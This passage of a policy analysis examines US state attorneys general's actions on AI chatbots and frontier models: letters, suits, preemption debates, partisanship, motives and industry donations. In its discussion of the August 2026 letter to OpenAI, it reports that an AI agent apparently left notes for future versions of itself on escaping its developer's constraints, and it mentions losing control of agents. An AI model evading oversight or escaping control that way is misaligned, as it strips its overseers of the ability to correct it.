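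This letter focused much more on catastrophic risk than the two that attorneys general had sent to chatbot companies in 2025. The attorneys general also admitted that state power was not enough, writing that they were working to hold developers accountable under existing state laws but that "federal oversight is urgently needed to prevent future disasters".

Fewer offices supported this request than had opposed the moratorium. Of the 36 jurisdictions that signed the November 2025 letter, 23 signed again, and Colorado, Oklahoma and Virginia joined them. The 13 that did not sign again included New Hampshire and Utah, which had helped lead the earlier letter. Attorneys general who agree in opposing a moratorium may still disagree about what Congress should do.

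The letter set no threshold for which models need testing and did not say which agency should run the tests or whether that agency could stop a release. The Senate draft reported nine days earlier specified whether the agency could stop a release, but it would also have overridden state AI laws, and the attorneys general refused to accept that.

### The argument for one national standard

The case for preemption is strongest for frontier models. A developer normally trains one model and sells it throughout the country. If California required one set of safety tests and New York another, the developer would have to satisfy both or keep the model out of a large market. In practice, the strictest big state could set the rules for the whole country, including people who can't vote in its elections. A startup, unlike a large developer, may also not be able to afford lawyers in fifty states.

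The federal government is also better placed to judge some of the worst dangers, because its officials have classified information about biological weapons and foreign hackers. They can also negotiate with other countries. A federal agency that could test models and block dangerous ones would go further than the states' disclosure laws and protect people in every state, including states whose legislatures had done nothing.

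The attorneys general have conceded much of this argument. In September they asked for federal testing standards, uniform investigations of incidents and international cooperation, none of which a state can provide alone.

The attorneys general mainly reply that Congress should not remove state protections before it has passed anything to replace them. Jeff Jackson, North Carolina's attorney general, said Congress cannot "fail to create real safeguards and then block the states". The ten-year ban would have allowed that, so it is much harder to defend than the later drafts. But a temporary ban can have the same fault if the accompanying federal duties are weak, and three years is a long time in AI development.

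States also object to a national standard that would bar them from setting stricter rules. Congress can instead set a floor of minimum rules that states may exceed, as it has done in many areas of consumer and environmental law. A floor would protect people in every state, but it would not give companies the single set of rules they want. The choice is hardest for model testing, where conflicting requirements could be costly. It is much easier for deception, because a company can comply with every state's deception law by telling the truth.

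State enforcement is a separate question from who writes the rules. The Minnesota Attorney General emphasized in *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026) that states must be able to enforce federal AI law. If only a federal agency can enforce a law, an administration that dislikes it can leave it unenforced. States are already preparing for more enforcement. In November, New York Attorney General James created a unit to enforce the state's AI laws and investigate potential harms, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

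Companies could object that attorneys general might interpret the same federal rule differently. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act partly addresses this problem by having the FTC issue the detailed rules that attorneys general enforce. A state must normally notify the FTC before it sues, and the commission can join the case. A similar arrangement for frontier AI would give developers one set of testing rules without leaving enforcement entirely to the president's appointees.

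## Party, expertise and motive among the attorneys general

All 23 Democratic state attorneys general and the District of Columbia's attorney general signed the September 2026 letter asking Congress to regulate AI. Oklahoma's Gentner Drummond was the only one of the 27 Republicans to sign. Yet a year earlier, more Republicans than Democrats had signed the first joint letter to chatbot companies. Party matters much more in some of these cases than in others, and the differences may help explain why attorneys general act.

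### Who took part

The table compares the main actions. The party counts for the joint letters are based on signature lists, with each signer matched to a party. These lists include those in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025) and NC Political News' *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Opposing Potential Ban*. The counts include the District of Columbia but not the territories.

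| Action | Democrats (D) and Republicans (R) | Harm | Legal basis | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to chatbot companies, August 2025 | 18 D, 24 R | Sexual conversations with children | No statute named | No specific commitments |
| Conditions on OpenAI, October 2025 | 2 D | Loss of nonprofit control; unsafe AI | Charity law | Binding terms, including a committee that can halt releases |
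| Letter to Congress against preemption, November 2025 | 22 D, 11 R | Loss of state protections | None needed | No ban from Congress; an executive order followed |
| Letter to chatbot companies, December 2025 | 18 D, 21 R | Sycophantic and delusional outputs | Consumer protection, product liability, privacy and criminal law | No public commitments by the deadline |
| Kentucky's suit against Character.AI, January 2026 | 1 R | Harm to children | Consumer protection and data privacy | Unresolved; the company is bankrupt |
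| Florida's suit against OpenAI, June 2026 | 1 R | Harm to ChatGPT users | Consumer protection, negligence, product liability, fraud and nuisance | Pending |
| Multistate subpoena to OpenAI, June 2026 | Two Democrats lead; full list not public | Harm to ChatGPT users | Investigative powers | OpenAI says it is cooperating |
| Letter to OpenAI, August 2026 | 15 R | Loss of control of AI agents | Consumer protection and data privacy | State subpoenas followed |
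| Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI, August 2026 | 1 R | Loss of control of AI agents | Consumer protection | No public findings |
| Letter to Congress, September 2026 | 24 D, 1 R | Catastrophic risk from frontier AI | None needed | No federal law yet |
| Eight suits against OpenAI, October 2026 | 1 D, 7 R | Harm to ChatGPT users; unsafe agents | Mainly consumer protection | Pending |
| Objection to Character.AI's sale, November 2026 | 42 offices from both parties | Sale of children's conversations | Consumer protection and privacy | Final terms exclude minors' accounts |
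| California's suit against OpenAI, November 2026 | 1 D | Loss of control of AI agents | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Pending |

Children's safety produced the broadest coalitions. About 78 percent of Democratic and 86 percent of Republican attorneys general signed the August 2025 letter, and the agreement has lasted. In February 2026, 40 attorneys general supported a Senate bill on children's online safety, according to Gibson Dunn's *The Rise of the State Attorneys General* (2026), an overview by a law firm that advises companies. That November, the National Association of Attorneys General announced that 45 had pressed Congress to protect children online.

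Republican attorneys general have brought most of the state lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users. Of the nine states that have sued, only Arizona has a Democratic attorney general. By contrast, 42 attorneys general joined the 2023 litigation against Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*. But Democrats lead the investigation behind the June subpoena, which Mealha (2026) called "sweeping" in *Multiple US states subpoena OpenAI over ChatGPT user safety amid IPO push*. New York and California may simply want to see OpenAI's records before deciding whether to sue.

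The parties also disagree about who should enforce new chatbot laws. Republican-led states are relying on their attorneys general, while Democrats are turning to consumer lawsuits, according to *Chatbot bills passed by US states diverge along political lines* (Miller, 2026).

Republican attorneys general worry about advanced AI too, though the September letter might suggest that only Democrats do. Seven weeks before that letter, 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to stop the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* confirms that all 15 were Republicans. The group cited a report that one agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's constraints. Brenna Bird of Iowa, who led the group, said that the AI had "weaponized itself, which is extremely scary", according to the Iowa Attorney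 General's Office. Steve Marshall condemned OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight" when he announced his subpoena in the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

The eight states that sued in October went further. They asked courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values, according to Reuters reporting quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI*. This may be the most drastic limit on AI development that any attorney general has sought, and seven of the eight who requested it are Republicans.

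The parties differ less about the danger than about whom to ask for help. Republicans went to OpenAI and to their own courts, while Democrats went to Congress. William Tong of Connecticut used the September letter to call Trump "worse than useless", Connecticut Daily Intel reported, so even a Republican who agreed with the letter about the danger had a political reason not to sign it. None of the 11 Republicans who had opposed preemption in November 2025 signed. Virginia did sign, after Jay Jones, a Democrat, had unseated its Republican attorney general.

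### Allies and opponents of the White House

The political scientists Nolette and Provost (2018) found, in *Change and Continuity in the Role of State Attorneys General*, that partisan coalitions of attorneys general increasingly sued the federal government, while attorneys general still cooperated across party lines against companies. *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers* (Weaver, Cease and Kromm, 2026) reports that in 2025 attorneys general again worked together on consumer protection, while Democrats filed more than 60 suits against the Trump administration. The two letters to chatbot companies and the September letter to Congress fit this pattern. The October suits don't, because they target a company but come almost entirely from one party.

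Some Republican attorneys general loyal to the president have sued OpenAI. Gibson Dunn reviewed 70 cases involving the administration and found nine states that had joined all of the Republican filings it tracked. Four of those states, Florida, Kansas, Montana and Nebraska, have sued OpenAI. This is good evidence that Republican attorneys general make their own decisions about AI companies. It would be stronger if the administration had opposed the suits, but the Justice Department has so far challenged only state laws written for AI.

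Only two Republican offices, New Hampshire's and Pennsylvania's, had not supported the administration in any of these cases, and both helped lead joint letters on AI in late 2025.

Party conflict among attorneys general can be much worse than this. When New York and Massachusetts investigated whether Exxon Mobil had hidden the risks of climate change, about a dozen Republican attorneys general went to court on the company's side (Nolette, 2017, *State Attorneys General and the Trump Administration*). No attorney general appears to have gone to court to defend OpenAI against another state.

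### Four possible motives

For a long time attorneys general mostly handled local matters, such as a funeral home cheating its customers. Nolette, a political scientist at Marquette University, dates their move beyond such work to the 1970s and 1980s, when Americans increasingly expected government to solve social problems. Congress also gave the states money and new powers to enforce federal laws.

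Nearly three-quarters of parents are concerned about AI's effect on children, according to figures the Pennsylvania Attorney General published with the December 2025 letter. That concern helps explain why officials from both parties signed letters about children. It doesn't explain the October suits, because parents in Illinois are presumably about as worried as parents in Idaho.

Many attorneys general want to become governors or senators. Klein, in *Does Method Matter?*, studied 450 attorneys general who served between 1970 and 2020. Of those first elected to the office, 62.4 percent later sought high political office, compared with 17 percent of those first appointed. Nearly half of the elected group ran for governor, and 15 percent won. Provost (2010), in *When is AG Short for Aspiring Governor?*, found that attorneys general active in multistate lawsuits were also likely to run for higher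 office. Lawsuits may build a reputation that makes a campaign possible, or attorneys general who already plan to run may file more of them.

Seven states do not elect their attorneys general. All seven of these attorneys general signed in August 2025, compared with 35 of the 43 in states that elect the office. If signing a letter were mainly a way to win votes, the seven should have been less inclined to sign. Five of them signed again in December, a slightly lower rate than in the states that elect the office.

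Ambition better explains how some officials behaved. Alan Wilson of South Carolina was running for governor when he helped lead the August letter. "We're not going to let Silicon Valley use our kids as lab rats," he said in the South Carolina Attorney General's *Attorney General Alan Wilson leads 44 AGs* (2025). Ken Paxton of Texas was running for the US Senate. He signed neither 2025 letter to the chatbot companies and conducted his own investigations, perhaps because acting alone would let him keep the credit.

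The eight October suits were filed in the plaintiffs' home courts less than three weeks before the midterm elections. Six of the eight offices were on the ballot, but so were about 30 of the 43 elected offices, so that alone is little reason for suspicion. The office has also become desirable in its own right, and members of Congress now give up their seats to run for it, according to *They're a path to becoming governor* (Mulvihill, 2024).

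**Policy conviction.** Some attorneys general have worked on AI policy in ways that would win few votes. Phil Weiser of Colorado told Congress that the country needed to encourage innovation while maintaining "effective oversight" and "a strong system of enforcement" (Weiser, in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*). He also criticized his own state's AI law. But he was also running for governor, so his actions could reflect conviction, ambition or both. Matthew Platkin is a better example because he helped nonprofits sue five AI companies after leaving office, although private lawyers also have fees to consider.

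The best explanation for the conditions on OpenAI's safety committee is that the attorneys general believed in them. The conditions brought their states no money, and few voters have heard of the committee.

Settlements with technology companies can bring states a lot of money. In 2025 Paxton won $1.375 billion from Google over data privacy, according to Weaver and colleagues. States can also sue without paying much in advance if outside lawyers work for a contingency fee, a share of whatever they win. The law firm Morgan Lewis predicted in *The Pendulum Swings* (November 2024) that plaintiffs' lawyers would compete harder for such work. Some states restrict these arrangements. According to MultiState's *AG 101*, Indiana passed a law in 2023 against contingency fees for the attorney general's outside lawyers, and other states require legislators to oversee large contracts.

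The October plaintiffs shared outside lawyers, and their filings contain nearly identical passages, as one would expect if a law firm had offered the same case to several states. That doesn't make the case weak, but it could affect a settlement. A firm that earns a percentage of the money has little financial reason to insist on independent safety testing. An attorney general who cares about safety would have to make sure that the negotiators did not trade the testing away.

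Money explains little else in the table, since the letters bring in no money and California's memorandum sets no penalties. Public demand best explains why so many offices signed letters about children. Ambition and money probably matter more when an attorney general decides whether to bring an expensive lawsuit.

### What they said about catastrophic risk in 2025

Attorneys general said very little about catastrophic risk in 2025. The broadest statement in the August letter was that AI's potential harms "dwarf the impact of social media" (quoted in 404 Media, 2025), which could cover almost anything. In the next sentence, the signers wished the companies success in "the race for AI dominance", which people worried about losing control of AI usually see as part of the problem.

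In December Dave Sunday of Pennsylvania called AI "extremely dangerous when unbridled", but he was talking about chatbots and the deaths described in that month's letter. The November letter to Congress mentioned California's new frontier AI law, SB 53, as an example of states filling gaps, according to JURIST, but the dangers it described were to consumers and children.

The exceptions were Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, who preserved a committee with power over frontier models. Even they explained their safety concerns mainly by citing two cases of harm to ChatGPT users. The former OpenAI employees who petitioned them had been much more explicit about the danger of AI that outperforms humans.

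The change came after the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. By September 30, Bonta was calling OpenAI and Anthropic "a top priority for our office" and saying it was "all hands on deck" (Cheng 2026, *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic*). Attorneys general thus took up catastrophic risk after an incident gave them something to investigate. Law enforcement normally works this way, but waiting for an incident is a serious limitation when the first one could be a catastrophe.

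### Where they get technical knowledge

The August 2026 letter to OpenAI shows how much attorneys general rely on others for technical facts. Its signers took their account of the attack from news reports, Hugging Face's technical timeline and OpenAI's own statement. They learned enough from these sources to request specific records, including the notes the agent had reportedly left, but they had no independent way to check whether OpenAI had omitted anything.

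On November 13, 2025, Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, a Democrat, and Derek Brown of Utah, a Republican, tried another approach. They formed an AI task force with OpenAI, Microsoft and other developers, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorneys General Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown Launch Nationwide Bipartisan AI Task* (2025). It has three jobs:

- identify new problems with AI, with help from experts and law enforcement
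- develop basic safeguards for AI developers to follow
- give attorneys general a permanent forum for coordinating their responses

Developers know things about their models that nobody else does, and most consumer protection divisions could not afford to hire people with comparable knowledge. But companies are helping to write their own safeguards, so they have reason to suggest measures they already take and to warn that anything stricter is impractical. The announcement gave no deadline for the safeguards and no way to enforce them, and it did not say who would settle a disagreement between a company and an attorney general.

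The partnership's founders still acted against the industry's interests. Twelve days later, Jackson and Brown helped lead the letter opposing a federal ban on state AI laws. Brown also signed the December letter to OpenAI, Microsoft and others, and the August 2026 demand that OpenAI stop its tests. Jackson had helped lead the first letter to the same companies but did not sign the December letter. There is no public evidence that the task force influenced his decision.

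Attorneys general also have sources other than the AI companies themselves. Letitia James invited AI workers in September 2026 to report unsafe conduct through New York's whistleblower portal, according to Connecticut Daily Intel. Thousands of lawyers have left federal agencies since January 2025, and many have joined advocacy groups or the offices of Democratic attorneys general, Gibson Dunn notes, citing the *New York Times*. These lawyers know how to investigate large companies, but few are likely to know how to contain an AI agent. Budgets are growing in some states, including Illinois, where legislators gave the attorney general's office an extra $15.7 million for fiscal year 2026. A small part of that could pay for several engineers.

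### Industry money and lobbying

The Attorney General Alliance, the nonprofit that runs the task force with Jackson and Brown, is described in Crowell & Moring's *Bipartisan State Attorneys General and Industry Leaders Launch National Task Force* (2025) as a bipartisan forum for policy and enforcement. Companies help fund the Alliance. Some have paid tens of thousands of dollars for exclusive access to officials who might later investigate them, according to Axios' *State AGs' corporate cash cow* (2022). Chris Toth, who had just stepped down as head of the rival National Association of Attorneys General, accused the Alliance of selling that access. He had an interest in criticizing a competitor, but there is other evidence. In 2024, about half the state attorneys general went on a trip to France sponsored by the Alliance, which receives money from lobbyists and companies, according to ABC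 News' *About half of US state AGs went on France trip*.

AI companies also give to the groups that help elect attorneys general. *AI Companies Are Funding the AGs Investigating Them* (Moore, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon have donated more than $2 million to the Democratic and Republican attorneys general associations since the start of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, Google gave each association $250,000, Meta $200,000 and Amazon $125,000. Anthropic gave $250,000 to the Republican group. Elon Musk's xAI gave $25,000 to the Democratic group while the company was suing Bonta over a California AI law and he was investigating its chatbot, Grok.

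Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft stopped or reduced their donations to both parties' groups for the 2022 midterms, then resumed them, according to The Guardian's *Top US firms that backed Voting Rights Act donate to groups* (2026). OpenAI first donated in April 2025, giving $75,000 to the Democratic association while Bonta and Jennings, both Democrats, were reviewing its restructuring. It gave the same amount to the Republican association in May. The timing makes the April gift look bad, but it does not prove that OpenAI was trying to influence the review, because the money went to the associations rather than to Bonta or Jennings.

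The donations did not protect the companies from lawsuits. Eight Republican and two Democratic attorneys general have since sued OpenAI, and Meta agreed to a settlement that could cost it up to $18 billion. But a donation could persuade an official to meet privately with a company before suing, or to drop a weaker case, and the public would rarely find out that an official had decided not to investigate.

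OpenAI is also lobbying state governments directly. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) reports that the company hired three people in September 2026 to work on state policy, including a former Obama administration official and a veteran Republican policy aide. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, favors "reverse federalism", in which large states adopt similar rules that become a national standard in practice. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife have given $25 million to a political group that wants Congress to override state AI laws, Moore reports. OpenAI could accept either outcome, since both would reduce the number of different rules it has to follow.

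### Policy made by lawsuit

Critics of activist attorneys general object to donations, but their deeper objection is that settlements can set national policy without a vote in Congress. In Law & Liberty's *Commandeering Federalism*, Nolette described how lawsuits and settlements had made attorneys general major players in national policy. He calls cases against companies "policy creating" when they end in settlements with detailed rules that the states then monitor, as the tobacco cases did. Some settlements run to hundreds of pages and read like an agency's regulations. Settlements can also govern business in states that never joined the case.

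Attorneys general have often turned to the courts after legislation failed. Nolette gives the examples of drug prices and climate change in Law & Liberty's *State Attorneys General Remain Unsteady Allies for Federalism*. AI fits this description well, and Kris Kobach of Kansas called it "foolish" to wait for Congress. The agreements with OpenAI also came from private negotiations, and no legislature approved them.

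Others think Nolette exaggerates. One response in Law & Liberty denied that attorneys general were ruining federalism, though it agreed that settlements are a poor substitute for legislation, partly because extending their terms to the rest of an industry takes political will. Another response there, *They're Not the Main Culprit*, argued that attorneys general had done less to expand federal regulation than he suggested.

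The attorneys general's best defense is that legislatures passed the laws they enforce. Consumer protection statutes are broad because lawmakers could not predict every kind of fraud. OpenAI can refuse to settle and have a judge decide what the law means, and a legislature that dislikes the ruling can change the statute. The attorneys general have also asked Congress to write rules for frontier AI, which they would be unlikely to do if they preferred to make policy in court.

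The law review article *State Public-Law Litigation in an Age of Polarization* takes a mainly positive view of such suits and credits states with democratic accountability. It also warns that other politicians and judges may turn against attorneys general whose cases look bitterly partisan. The October plaintiffs would be less open to accusations of partisanship if more Democrats joined them.

How convincing the defense is depends on what a state asks for. An Idaho judge who rules that OpenAI lied to parents about ChatGPT is applying an ordinary law to a new product. But if the judge bars OpenAI from developing self-improving models until it can ensure their alignment, Idaho will have set national policy on one of the hardest questions in AI without a vote by people in the other 49 states.
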